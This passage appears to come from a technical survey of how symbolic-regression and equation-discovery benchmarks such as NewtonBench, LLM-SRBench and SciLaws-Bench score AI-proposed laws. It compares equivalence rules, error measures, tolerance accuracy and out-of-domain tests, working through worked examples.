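| A: constant three times too large | pass | pass | pass |
| B: exponent 1.52 | fail | pass | pass |
| C: sum of three terms | fail | fail | pass |
| D: inverse-square law, refitted | fail | pass | pass |

If the exponents are fixed, C fails the test in either direction, because no choice of coefficients makes a constant plus multiples of 1/r and 1/r² equal to a multiple of r^−1.5.

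C becomes m1·m2·(c1 + c2/r + c3/r^c4) when exponents are free. Setting c1 and c2 to zero and c4 to 1.5 gives the hidden law exactly, so C passes the one-way test. It would fail if it were written with r·r instead of r², because there would be no exponent to free. All four submissions, including the textbook law, D, therefore pass under the loosest rule.

### Is 2.72 the same exponent as e?

Suppose a system submits k·q1³·q2²/r^2.72 for the hard Coulomb law, in which the exponent of r is e. This fails NewtonBench's requirement of an exact match if the requirement is taken literally, but so does any finite decimal, including 2.71828 and Python's built-in value of e, which is rounded to 15 places. The examples in the instructions don't help much, because 4.03 and 2.02 are off by about 1%, whereas 2.72 differs from e by only 0.06%.

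The measurements available to the system are a better guide. If it keeps the charges constant and increases the distance between them from 1 to 10, the force falls by a factor of 522.7 with an exponent of e and 524.8 with an exponent of 2.72. This difference is obvious in the output of a noise-free simulator with 16 digits. Rejecting 2.72 is therefore fair in the default setting, and it is consistent with rejecting 1.52 for 1.5.

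An exponent of 2.71828 should pass, because it changes the force by only about four parts per million over the same distance and any physicist would recognise it as e. A tolerance of 0.0001 on exponents would give both verdicts, although the exact threshold is a convention.

The tolerance for a recovered constant should grow with the measurement noise. Suppose a system takes 200 measurements, half at distance 0.1 and half at distance 10. With random errors of 1%, it can determine the exponent to within about 0.0003, which is enough to tell 2.72 from e. With errors of 10%, the uncertainty grows to about 0.003, more than the gap of 0.0017 between the two, so requiring e would reward a lucky guess.

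### The base-10 logarithm

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a judge and list one pair of formulas that they think it wrongly accepted as equivalent. The hidden law is ln(N0^1.5)·exp(−λ + √t), a variant of radioactive decay in which N0 is the initial number of atoms, t is time and λ is the decay constant. The submission has log10 in place of ln, which makes its output too small everywhere by a factor of ln 10, or about 2.303. Zheng and colleagues say the model mistakenly absorbed this factor into a constant.

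Whether that was a mistake depends on whether λ is a hidden constant or an input. If λ is a hidden constant, exp(−λ) is a scale factor, and lowering λ by ln(ln 10), about 0.834, multiplies the output by 2.303. The two families then coincide and GPT-4.1 was right, provided that λ may be negative. NewtonBench's values for λ lie between 0.001 and 0.1, so the shifted value would be below zero. If λ is an input, each test point sets its value, so it can't be shifted. The law as written then has no free constants, and the submission is wrong.

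The paper is unclear about whether λ is an input or an unknown constant. Its descriptions of the decay variables cover only N0 and t, and it says that every hidden law contains a physical constant, which in this formula could only be λ. But it also writes the law as a function of N0, λ and t, and gives a range from which to draw λ for the numerical test. In addition, one of the other decay laws replaces λ with λ^1.5 and changes nothing else, which would not alter the law if λ were an unknown constant. So λ is probably an input, and Zheng and colleagues were right to call the verdict an error.

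GPT-4.1's answer was still a reasonable reading of its instructions. They describe constants that scale the output as interchangeable, and none of the seven worked examples covers a law without a free constant. SRBench's rule would also accept the submission, because the ratio of the two formulas is constant. A benchmark could prevent such disputes by listing each law's free constants and the values they may take.

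### Scoring the constants separately

The main argument for ignoring constants is that structure is the part of a law that carries over to new cases, such as the unseen crystals in SciLaws-Bench. Another is that a pass/fail mark requiring correct constants would fail both A and D, although A needs only a new value for k and D has the wrong dependence on distance.

But constants can change the kind of behavior a law predicts, as well as the amount. If the constant in the gravity law is negative, masses repel each other, and a scoring rule that allows any scale factor accepts this unless it also fixes the sign. The frequency of a damped oscillator is √(k/m − (b/2m)²), where k is the stiffness of the spring, m the mass and b the damping. With k = m = 1, a damping of 1 gives a frequency of about 0.87. A damping of 3 makes the number under the root negative, so the mass doesn't oscillate. When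 the simulator is noise-free, an AI system should also usually be able to get such values right.

Scoring structure and constants separately addresses both concerns. NewtonBench partly does this by reporting a numerical error alongside symbolic accuracy, and its overview figure shows a submission with full symbolic accuracy and an RMSLE of 1.16. A numerical error alone doesn't show whether the structure or the constants caused it, but a scorer can distinguish the two by measuring the error before and after refitting the free constants. Refitting removes A's error but not D's, because no constant turns r^−2 into r^−1.5.

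The scorer can also report the relative error of each constant, which is 200% for A. This error is meaningful only when the structure is right. In D, k′ has different units from k, and its best value depends on the fitting method, so there is no correct value to compare it with.

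## Numerical fit and accuracy within a tolerance

A numerical score compares outputs instead of formulas. The scorer chooses test points, computes the true output y and the submission's output ŷ at each one, and combines the errors into a single number. This requires no algebra and works for any Python function that runs, even one with loops or if-statements. But the ranking of two submissions can reverse depending on where the test points lie and how the scorer measures and combines the errors.

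### NMSE and R²

Normalised mean squared error (NMSE) divides a submission's squared error by the spread of the true outputs:

NMSE = Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Both sums run over all test points, and ȳ is the average true output. A perfect submission scores 0, one that always returns the average scores 1, and there is no upper limit. The coefficient of determination, R², is 1 − NMSE, so it gives the same information on a reversed scale. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports R² and also uses it as a reward to train a language model to find equations. It replaces negative rewards with zero because a reward with no lower limit can make training unstable.

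Squaring the errors gives large outputs most of the weight. In NewtonBench's gravity test, where masses go up to 1,000, both masses exceed 100 at about one in nine test points. Those points account for 98% of the squared error for each of submissions A, B, C and D.

D, the inverse-square law, benefits from this because it is most accurate at short distances, where the forces are largest. With its constant fitted to the forces (k′ = 1.14k), D has an NMSE of about 0.02 and an R² of about 0.98, although its exponent is wrong. A has the right exponent, but its constant is three times too large, so its NMSE is 4.2 and its R² is −3.2. If the constant were three times too small, the NMSE would be only 0.47, because a positive underestimate is never off by more than the true output.

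NMSE also depends on its denominator, the variance of the true outputs. Suppose the true outputs lie evenly between 100 and 101 and a submission is 1% too high everywhere. Its NMSE is about 12, because an error of about 1 is large compared with the spread of the outputs, even though a 1% error would satisfy many scientists.

### RMSLE

NewtonBench uses the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) instead:

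RMSLE = √( (1/N) · Σ(log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1))² )

Here N is the number of test points. Zheng and colleagues prefer this measure because it is numerically more stable than NMSE and better suited to physical quantities that span several orders of magnitude. When outputs are far above 1, the added 1 hardly matters and RMSLE measures ratios. A threefold overestimate and a threefold underestimate then both give an error of about 1.10 (ln 3). Without a code interpreter, GPT-5 averaged an RMSLE of 0.25 on NewtonBench and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.33. For large outputs, these averages correspond to being wrong by factors of about 1.3 and 76.

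When outputs are far below 1, log(y + 1) is almost equal to y, so RMSLE measures plain differences. The effect on submission A is large, as two points show for k = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵:

| Masses | Distance | True force | Force from A | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 | 67 | 201 | 1.09 |

A's force is three times too large in both rows, but the second error counts about 900 times as much as the first. At the first point, a submission with a negative constant would also get an error of 0.001, and one that returned zero for every input would get about half that.

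The score therefore depends on the units. Over NewtonBench's full range of masses and distances, A has an RMSLE of about 0.30. If the simulator returned forces in micronewtons instead of newtons, every force would be above 2 and A's RMSLE would rise to about 1.10.

### NewtonBench's test points

Zheng and colleagues chose the laws and input ranges so that the true outputs are always positive, and they filter out outliers. This filter, the logarithmic sampling and the averaging over 5,000 points can all hide errors.

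Averaging over thousands of points hides errors in small regions. If the outputs are large and a submission is wrong by a factor of 2.7 at 1% of the points but exact elsewhere, its RMSLE is only 0.1.

The logarithmic scale puts as many masses between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. This tests a law fairly across its whole range, but it makes most gravitational forces tiny. Their median is about 0.012, and only about 7% exceed 1, so the added 1 hides most of A's error at most points. If masses and distances were spread evenly on a linear scale, the median force would be around 1.

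The outlier filter uses the modified Z-score, 0.6745·(x − median)/MAD, where MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. Zheng and colleagues don't specify the cut-off or whether the filter applies to the outputs or to the errors. With the usual cut-off of 3.5, either version would remove the gravity points with the largest forces, more than a quarter of the total. A's RMSLE would fall from 0.30 to about 0.04, but a submission that returned zero everywhere would do better, at about 0.02.

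RMSLE is also hard to compare across laws. Zheng and colleagues group their altered laws by how badly the laws violate physical principles. Among laws of medium difficulty, agents without an interpreter had similar symbolic accuracy on the most plausible group (37.3%) and the least plausible (38.5%), but their RMSLE was 1.44 on the most plausible group and 3.74 on the least plausible. The least plausible group includes laws such as Q = c/(m^2.5·ΔT), in which the heat Q grows without limit as the temperature difference ΔT approaches zero. A wrong exponent in a law like this can cause an error of many orders of magnitude, which probably explains much of the gap in RMSLE.

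### Scores relative to the best published formula

In the real-data part of SciLaws-Bench, where the true law is unknown, Huang and colleagues score each submission against the best published formula for the same problem. Each problem has one main measure, such as root mean squared error or R². For measures on which lower is better, the score is:

score = 1 − ½ · (error of the submission / error of the published formula)

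Negative results count as 0. A submission scores 1 for a perfect prediction, 0.75 for half the published formula's error, 0.5 for equal error, and 0 for twice the error or more. For R², the calculation is the same, with 1 − R² as the error.

This puts problems with different units on one scale, but the scale isn't quite uniform. Because 1 − R² is a squared error, halving the typical error gives a score of 0.875 on a problem scored with R² and 0.75 on one scored with root mean squared error. The score also depends on how good the published formula is. If that formula differs from the data only by measurement noise, no submission can score much above 0.5, while a poor formula leaves plenty of room for improvement.

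GPT-6 had the highest average score, 0.51, and GPT-4o-mini the lowest, 0.21. A model can average near 0.5 without usually tying with the published formula, because better and worse results cancel out. Huang and colleagues count a score above 0.52 as an improvement. GPT-6 achieved this on 59% of the problems where none of the 14 models could recall the published formula, and on 36% of those where all 14 could.

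A model can also score near 0.5 by recalling the published formula and tying with it, as GPT-5.5 did on a problem about the Earth's gravity. On a problem about chiller efficiency, GPT-5.5 fitted a new formula and scored 0.81. The higher score shows better prediction, but as Huang and colleagues note, it doesn't establish that the model found the underlying mechanism.

### Refitting constants before scoring

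Some SciLaws-Bench problems cover several groups, such as different crystals, each with its own constants. Nobody can know a group's constants without data from that group, so Huang and colleagues split each test group's data in two. They fit the group's constants on one part and score the formula on the other.

Refitting makes the score depend less on the values of the constants and more on the form of the law. If only the scale factor were refitted in the gravity example, a single noise-free measurement would make A perfect. The largest relative error of B, whose exponent is 1.52, could fall from 4.5% to 2.3%. D's could not fall below 52% unless the exponent were refitted too.

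The fitting method also affects the result. D's largest relative error is 64% when its constant is fitted to the forces (1.14k) and 78% when it is fitted to their logarithms (1.78k). A constant of 1.52k gives the lowest possible value, 52%. A fair scorer would fit the constants using the same error measure that it reports.

Formulas with many free constants gain the most from refitting. A formula with three free constants can often pass exactly through three calibration points even if it is wrong. Scoring on separate points exposes some of these wrong formulas, and Huang and colleagues also check whether a formula has too many fitted constants.

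### Accuracy within a tolerance

The measures so far give a number with no natural boundary between right and wrong. Accuracy within a tolerance sets one. As Shojaee and colleagues define it for LLM-SRBench, a submission passes if

max |ŷ − y| / |y| ≤ τ

The maximum is the largest relative error at any test point, and τ is the tolerance. They use τ = 0.1, so a system passes a problem only if every prediction is within 10% of the true value. They report the percentage of problems passed separately for in-domain points and, where available, out-of-domain points.

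The table gives in-domain results for the four gravity submissions, with masses and distances drawn as in NewtonBench and no outlier filter. D appears with two of its possible constants.

| Submission | NMSE | RMSLE | Largest relative error | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant three times too large | 4.2 | 0.30 | 200% | fail | fail |
| B: exponent 1.52 | 0.00009 | 0.004 | 4.5% | pass | fail |
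| C: sum of three terms | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 4.6% | pass | fail |
| D: inverse-square law, k′ = 1.14k | 0.02 | 0.07 | 64% | fail | fail |
| D: inverse-square law, k′ = 1.52k | 0.13 | 0.06 | 52% | fail | fail |

All three measures rank A last, although it needs only a new constant. B and C get the same verdicts, although B has the right form with a slightly wrong exponent and C has a different form. C illustrates Hua and colleagues' warning that heavily optimised coefficients can give a wrong formula a small error.

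A smaller τ would not solve this problem in general. Adding more powers of 1/r to C can bring it arbitrarily close to r^−1.5 on the range from 1 to 10, so some formula of the wrong form will pass at any tolerance above zero.

For a formula of the right form, τ determines how wrong the exponent can be. If the system chooses the most favourable constant, any exponent between about 1.41 and 1.59 passes at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, only exponents between 1.491 and 1.509 pass. These limits also depend on the range of distances. If r ran only from 1 to 1.49, even the inverse-square law could pass at τ = 0.1.

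### Outputs near zero and the number of points

Dividing by the true output can turn a small error into a large relative error when that output is close to zero. The physics problems in LLM-SRBench concern oscillators, whose acceleration repeatedly passes through zero. For a simpler example, suppose the law is y = sin t and a submission returns sin t + 0.001. The error is a thousandth of the oscillation's amplitude, and the NMSE is about 0.000002. The relative error exceeds 10% only when sin t is between −0.01 and 0.01, which is 0.6% of the time. But 500 random test points have about a 96% chance of including at least one such point, which is enough for the submission to fail at τ = 0.1.

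Normalized mean squared error (NMSE) can be small even when many relative errors are large. When Shojaee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo descriptions of 36 chemistry problems but no data, it reached an NMSE of 0.0023 but passed only three problems at a tolerance of τ = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini had an NMSE about ten times as high but passed five.

Because the score uses a maximum, adding test points can only make it stricter. Submission B misses by more than 4% when the distance exceeds 7.7, which happens at about 11% of the points. With τ = 0.04, it would pass 30% of tests with ten random points and almost no tests with 100. Two benchmarks with the same τ are therefore comparable only if they use similar numbers of points or the submissions are far from the threshold.

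Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) still chose this measure over NMSE and R² to evaluate *SR-Scientist*, a system in which a language model writes code to analyse data, proposes equations and improves them over many rounds. They tested it on the synthetic part of LLM-SRBench, where R² barely separated the methods. With the same language model, the search method LaSR had an average R² of 0.991, and LLM-SR and SR-Scientist both had 0.998. At τ = 0.01, however, they passed on 12%, 41% and 49% of problems, respectively.

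NMSE separated them better, but a few bad fits dominated the averages. On the physics problems, LLM-SR's average NMSE was 0.003 and its median was 0.000009. Xia and colleagues also rejected the median, because it ignores most of the distribution. A pass rate avoids both problems, since a bad fit counts as one failure, however large its error.

A pass rate counts near misses and wild failures the same. This makes it a poor training signal, so Xia and colleagues train their model using the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average relative error over all points. The reward rises from 0 at an error of 100% to 1 at 0.1%, increasing by the same amount with each tenfold reduction in error. B and C both have average errors of a little over 2%, so each would earn a reward of about 0.55, and training on this reward would not favor B's form over C's.

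### Different rules under one name

Shojaee and colleagues credit their measure to two earlier papers, one of which uses a noticeably different rule. Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, trained a neural network to predict equations from data and tested each equation on 10,000 points. A point counts as correct if

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.001 + 0.05·|ŷ|

and an equation passes if more than 95% of its points are correct. This differs from LLM-SRBench's formula in three ways. It lets up to 5% of the points fail by any amount, it adds a fixed allowance of 0.001, and it measures relative error against the prediction instead of the true value.

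The last of these has little effect when the tolerance is 5%, but the fixed allowance matters much more. It prevents failures near zero, so the submission sin t + 0.001 passes. However, it also passes badly wrong submissions when the outputs are small enough. If the masses in the gravity example never exceeded 3, the largest force would be about 0.0006, and a submission that always returned zero would pass. Over NewtonBench's full range, B and C pass and A and D fail, as they do under LLM-SRBench's rule at τ = 0.1.

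Biggio and colleagues also report a second version, in which an equation passes if its R² exceeds 0.95. They found that the two versions correlate strongly, but the versions can disagree. With its constant fitted to the forces, D has an R² of 0.98 and passes the second version.

The other paper that Shojaee and colleagues credit is a 2022 paper by Kamienny and colleagues. According to Xia and colleagues, both papers discard the worst 5% of predictions, and SR-Scientist's evaluation does the same so that a single outlier can't decide the result. Xia and colleagues use the same formula as LLM-SRBench, which takes the maximum over all test points, and mention the discarding only in the text after it. A reader who compares only the formulas would therefore miss the difference.

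Discarding 5% of the points doesn't change the verdicts on A, B, C and D, whose errors are spread over much of the range. But sin t + 0.001 now passes at τ = 0.1, since only 0.6% of its points fail. At τ = 0.01, about 6.4% of its points fail, so it would usually still be rejected. The rule also means that a submission can be completely wrong in a small region, such as near a resonance, and still pass.

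The thresholds have also changed. Biggio and colleagues allow 5% plus the fixed amount, Shojaee and colleagues allow 10%, and Xia and colleagues allow 1% or 0.1%. A pass rate means little unless it is reported with the threshold τ and the treatment of outliers.

Some later papers make comparison harder by reporting ranks. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method that measures how much each term contributes to an equation's accuracy and removes the least useful ones. The paper tests the method on 128 LLM-SRBench problems and cites Shojaee and colleagues for the definition of accuracy at 0.1. In its main comparison, the method has an average rank of 1.12 on in-domain points, and LLM-SR has 2.38. These ranks show which method did better under the paper's token limit, but not how many problems either one passed.

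The label, usually written Acc with a subscript of 0.1, is also easy to misread as an NMSE below 0.1, which is a far weaker requirement. D would meet that weaker requirement with k′ = 1.14k, even though its largest relative error is 64%.

### How scores fall as the tolerance tightens

Xia and colleagues report results for the same runs at two thresholds, which shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Each figure is the percentage of 129 problems passed, averaged over three runs. Like PySR, uDSR is a search program that doesn't use a language model.

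| Method | Language model | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-Scientist | GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 49.4% |
| SR-Scientist | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| LLM-SR | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| LLM-SR | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 11.4% |
| PySR | none | 29.5% | 14.5% |
| uDSR | none | 29.5% | 12.4% |

Most of these scores fall by half or more, but SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B loses less than a quarter of its passes. PySR and uDSR tie at the looser threshold and differ by two percentage points at the stricter one.

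Tightening the tolerance τ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers pass rates more in some subjects than in others. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, SR-Scientist's pass rate falls from 86.7% to 69.3% in materials science and from 40.7% to 5.6% in chemistry. In chemistry it also loses its lead over LLM-SR, which falls from 36.1% to 9.3%.

The data in these runs contain no added noise, so a formula of the right form with well-fitted constants should pass at both thresholds. Most of the chemistry equations that passed only at 0.01 were therefore probably either approximations like C or formulas of the right form whose constants the optimiser had not fitted well enough. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, but refitting the constants with a better optimiser could.

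Changing the measure can matter as much as changing the threshold. On Hua and colleagues' benchmark, uDSR and LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had almost the same average R² (0.349 and 0.355), but uDSR passed the tolerance test on 2.7% of the problems and LLM-SR on 22.1%. Hua and colleagues' trained model beat PySR clearly on R² (0.808 to 0.663) but only narrowly on the tolerance test (40.4% to 39.8%), so its advantage came mostly from getting closer on problems where neither method passed.

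## Error outside the range of the data

Submissions B and C both pass a 10% tolerance test for distances from 1 to 10. At r = 30, the force from B is about 7% too small. But the bracket in C reaches zero at r ≈ 25.6 and is negative beyond that, so C predicts that distant masses repel each other. Many benchmarks therefore also test submissions on inputs outside the range of the data.

### The argument and its premises

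The case for such tests rests on three premises:

1. Many different formulas fit any finite range of data to within a given tolerance.
2. The hidden law also produces the outputs beyond that range, so an exact copy of it has no error there.
3. A formula that fits only because its coefficients suit the range has no reason to stay accurate beyond it.

If all three hold, error outside the range should expose false laws that fit well inside it.

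C illustrates the first premise. The second is true by construction when a benchmark generates its own data, but it covers only exact copies, not a submission with the right form and a slightly wrong constant. The third tends to hold but is not guaranteed. If two polynomials of degree 5 or less differ by at most 0.001 between x = −1 and x = 1, they can differ by up to 0.362 at x = 2. For polynomials of degree 10 or less, the limit is about 262. These are worst cases, and some pairs stay close.

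Flexible curves often fit well inside the range of the data but poorly outside it, as the third premise predicts. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of an object cooling under Newton's law. It matched those data closely but predicted that the object would become colder than the room. Biggio and colleagues tested Gaussian processes, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through data without finding an equation, and found them very accurate inside the range and poor outside it.

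The gravity submissions give a more mixed picture. D has the constant k′ = 1.14k here.

| Submission | Error at r = 15 | Error at r = 30 | Where the error exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant three times too large | +200% | +200% | everywhere |
| B: exponent 1.52 | −5% | −7% | beyond r ≈ 194 |
| C: sum of three terms | −20% | −145% | beyond r ≈ 12.9 |
| D: inverse-square law | −71% | −79% | already inside the range |

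The test separates B from C, as intended, but A still comes last despite having the right form, as it did within the range of the data. The order of C and D depends on the measure. With fixed masses and distances spread evenly from 10 to 30, C has a lower NMSE than D (0.80 versus 2.5) but a larger maximum relative error. A's relative error is the same at every distance, which suggests that only its scale is wrong.

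### What benchmarks hold back

The simplest approach is to widen the input ranges. Biggio and colleagues extend each variable's range by its own width on both sides, so 1 to 5 becomes −3 to 9. Some test points still fall within the original range, which makes up a third of the extended range for one variable and 1/27 for three. Distances from 1 to 10 would become −8 to 19, and the altered gravity law has no real value at a negative distance, although C does. Biggio and colleagues keep undefined outputs in their main score because these outputs also help show whether an equation is right.

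Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, train on inputs between −2 and 2 and test only outside that range, with every input between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4. For systems that evolve in time, *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) draws new starting conditions and parameters from three times the training range.

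LLM-SRBench holds back data from later times for testing. SciLaws-Real uses several kinds of split, depending on the problem. Huang and colleagues hold back data from a wider input range, a later period or a different experimental condition, though some of their splits only test interpolation. For grouped data, they hold back whole groups. For example, the crystals in the test don't appear in the training data, though the wavelengths may.

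Huang and colleagues also tell the system the input ranges of the held-out data, so a system considering something like C could evaluate it over those ranges before submitting and notice the change of sign. Biggio and colleagues can extend a range as far as they like because they know the equation, but someone building a benchmark from real measurements can only set aside some of the existing data. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026), which concerns partial differential equations, notes that extrapolation tests are urgently needed in real applications, but that the observations to run them are often lacking.

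### How demanding is LLM-SRBench's split?

In LLM-SRBench's time-based problems, the 500 held-out points run from t = 54 to t = 60, which extends the time range by a ninth. In the materials problems, the held-out points are those with the highest temperatures, roughly 543 to 573 kelvin if the temperatures are evenly spread.

The time-based laws give a rate of change, however, and the submission receives both the time and the current state, which is a concentration, a population, or an oscillator's position and velocity. Even when the test times are later than those in the data, the states may still fall within the data's range.

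One of the chemistry laws is dA/dt = −k·A + k_w·cos(ln(A + 1)), where A is a concentration. If both constants are 0.19 and A starts at 1, A settles at about 0.825 and changes by only about 0.0000002 between t = 54 and t = 60. Shojaee and colleagues removed constant solutions, but a solution that changes early and then settles is not constant.

The test barely checks the formula's structure for such a system. The law is nearly a straight line over such a narrow range of A, so a straight line with the right slope and zero point would pass.

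The test requires extremely accurate constants, though, because the true rate is nearly zero, about −6 × 10⁻⁸ at t = 54. If a submission has the right form but its k_w is too large by one part in a million, its rate is off by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the size of the true rate. The submission then fails the 10% tolerance test and has an NMSE above 100.

Many of the physics laws include a driving force F0·sin t, which keeps the oscillator moving. One cycle of that force takes 6.28 time units, so the test window covers most of a cycle and may largely repeat earlier states. A population that is still growing at t = 54 does reach new sizes, so predicting them tests extrapolation.

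### Errors inside and outside the range

Shojaee and colleagues found that every method had a higher NMSE out of domain than in domain. LLM-SR had the lowest errors in both settings, and models that answered without data had the highest. The gap was wider in chemistry and biology than in physics and materials science, although the equations were similarly complex.

Reactions and populations often approach a steady state, while driven oscillators keep moving. This may explain part of the difference, because near a steady state the outputs vary so little that NMSE divides by a tiny number.

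*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) gives figures for 109 of the synthetic problems. The paper's own method, LLM-SR-UQ, keeps up to 24 competing equations instead of one. Ensemble-SINDy fits sums of terms from a fixed library.

| Method | Median NMSE, in-domain | Median NMSE, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR-UQ, with feedback on fitting errors | 0.00000002 | 0.00006 |
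| Ensemble-SINDy | 0.0000003 | 0.063 |
| LLM-SR | 0.000004 | 0.0022 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one equation without a search | 0.02 | 2.8 |

Ensemble-SINDy's in-domain error is about 13 times smaller than LLM-SR's, but its out-of-domain error is about 29 times larger. Choosing between them by in-domain fit would therefore mean picking the one that extrapolates worse.

Out-of-domain points can also look harder by NMSE but easier by the tolerance test. On the biology problems, Saveliev and colleagues report that LLM-SR's NMSE rose from 0.29 in domain to 139 out of domain, but its pass rate at a 10% tolerance also rose, from 14% to 19%. Four of their seven methods passed more often out of domain. This may be because a short window contains fewer distinct states at which a formula can miss.

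### What the correlation with symbolic accuracy shows

Shojaee and colleagues also found that methods with higher symbolic accuracy passed the tolerance test more often and had lower NMSE on out-of-domain data. The researchers call the correlation strong and conclude that out-of-domain error is a powerful way to assess whether a method finds equations that generalise, and that GPT-4o's verdicts on equivalence are sound.

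Each point in the main comparison is an average over all the synthetic problems for one method paired with one language model. Four methods and three models give at most 12 points. A second comparison separates the four fields, which gives at most 48 points. The points share methods and models, so they aren't independent.

A correlation between methods' average scores is weak evidence about individual answers. Suppose one method recovers 10 laws out of 100 and passes the out-of-domain test on 30, while a better method recovers 20 and passes on 60. The two scores rise together, yet both methods could have failed the test on every law they recovered, since 10 + 30 and 20 + 60 are both below 100. That extreme is unlikely, but the averages cannot rule it out. They show that better methods tend to do better on both measures, which could simply reflect general ability.

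Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast in SciLaws-Bench. Average predictive fit and average structural recovery had a correlation of 0.83 across 14 models, but the correlation across tasks for GPT-6 alone was only 0.06. This comparison is limited because fit comes from the real data and recovery from the simulator, so the two scores belong to different submissions and different target laws. It still shows that GPT-6's success on a problem in one setting barely predicted its success on that problem in the other.

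To support a claim about individual answers, a benchmark would have to report how often each method's submissions that pass the out-of-domain test are also equivalent to the hidden law.

### Correct laws that extrapolate badly

A small error in a constant can cause a prediction error that grows quickly. Suppose a population follows e^(0.5t) and a system submits e^(0.505t). The prediction is 5% too high at t = 10 and 35% too high at t = 60, although the form is right and the growth rate is off by only 1%.

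The problem is worse in chaotic systems. In the rule x → a·x·(1 − x) with a = 4, small errors double at each step on average. If a submission's value of a is too low by one part in ten billion, its predictions no longer resemble the true sequence after about 33 steps. No realistic measurement would determine a precisely enough to delay this for long.

How much this matters depends on what the submission predicts. In LLM-SRBench, the submission is given the true state at each test point and predicts only the rate of change. The growth law with a rate of 0.505 is 1% off at every time, because errors don't accumulate. In a rollout, the submission computes every later state from an initial one. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* recommends long rollouts from varied starting conditions because they test whether an equation is stable. For chaotic systems, a scorer should compare trajectories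 only over a short time.

A benchmark can also measure how much extrapolation error comes from the fitted constants alone, by fitting the constants in the hidden law's equation to the data the system had and testing the fitted equation on the same out-of-domain points. If the fitted equation does no better than the submission, the submission's error is not a reason to reject its form.

### False laws that extrapolate well

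A false law passes if the part it gets wrong is negligible at the test points. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which slightly noisy data cannot distinguish at large x. At x = 1,000, the logarithm changes the result by seven parts per million. At x = 0.5, the first formula gives 0.25 and the second −0.44, so the test would need to include small inputs.

Three of LLM-SRBench's 25 materials laws contain a term of this kind. In one of them, the stress in a material under strain ε at temperature T is

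E0·ε·(1 − α·(T − T0)) + η·ε·exp(−(T − T0)²).

Five kelvin from T0, the last term is about a hundred-billionth of its peak. If T0 is near 316 kelvin, as in another of the materials laws, the term is effectively zero at all the held-out temperatures, so a submission that omits it would pass the out-of-domain test. Only in-domain points within a few kelvin of T0 could reveal the omission.

Testing at later times may not reveal a wrong law if all the data come from one run of the system. For a frictionless spring in suitable units, x² + v² stays constant, where x is the position and v the velocity. If that constant is 1, the formulas −x and −x·(x² + v²) give the same acceleration however long the run lasts. A new run with three times the amplitude would distinguish them, because the second formula would give nine times the acceleration of the first.

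When the available data cannot distinguish between two laws, the best answer is to report both. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* therefore counts how often a method flags such a case as ambiguous instead of confidently returning one equation.

Cham and colleagues use disagreement between equations to estimate uncertainty. They first used errors inside the range of the data to set intervals around the predictions of LLM-SR's best equation. These intervals should have contained 90% of the true outputs. They contained 89% inside the range but only 63% outside it. The researchers then kept 24 equations and widened the intervals wherever the equations' predictions differed, which raised coverage outside the range to 93%. Disagreement between equations that fit the same data is a useful warning of error, and it shows where another measurement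 would be most informative.

### Can low extrapolation error stand in for recovery?

Garmaev and colleagues argue that low extrapolation error is a "practical proxy" for recovering the true equation up to algebraic equivalence. They reason that symbolic checks are unreliable and that models that only approximate the data typically fail outside the training range.

Some of their results support this. On a ratio of two quadratic polynomials, PySR's mean squared error, averaged over five runs, was 0.00005 inside the range of the data and 2.1 outside it, so the in-range error alone would not have shown the failure.

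The choice of test region can make extrapolation the easier test. Several of the laws are fractions whose denominators reach zero inside the training range, where the output grows towards infinity. Garmaev and colleagues made sure that this never happens in the outer region. SINDy lacked the terms it needed for a ratio of two linear functions, and its error on that law was 50 inside the training range and 6.5 outside.

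A formula can also have low error but contain unnecessary terms. Garmaev and colleagues found that the formulas from their own method varied in size between runs on the more complex fractions. They suggest that some of these formulas may have kept terms with a negligible effect on the error.

On biology problems, the method of Saveliev and colleagues passed the out-of-domain tolerance test 64% of the time on average, but its symbolic accuracy was 17%. Even if every equation judged correct also passed the test, only about a quarter of the passes would have come with a correct equation. The true share could be somewhat higher if the symbolic scoring missed equivalent forms.

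Low extrapolation error is good evidence that a formula predicts well in the region tested, but weak evidence that it is the hidden law. The evidence is stronger when the test points lie where plausible rival formulas disagree. Cham and colleagues use a stricter test for recovery. They refit the candidate's constants and require its predictions to match the law's on the training data, both test sets and additional points further out.

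### When the system chooses its own range

The benchmark's designers decide what counts as outside the range when the data is a fixed table, but a system that queries a simulator sets the range itself by choosing its queries. An agent that measures the altered gravity law only between r = 1 and r = 10 may settle on C. One more query at r = 100 would rule C out, because the simulator would return an attractive force, whereas C predicts a repulsive one about 14 times as strong.

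When an agent chooses its own experiments, its failure to extrapolate partly reflects poor choices. NewtonBench tests its gravity law at distances from 1 to 10. Those test points can fall outside the data of an agent that measured only from 1 to 2, and inside the data of one that measured from 0.1 to 100. Two agents' errors on the same points therefore cannot be compared as extrapolation errors unless the benchmark also reports where each agent measured.

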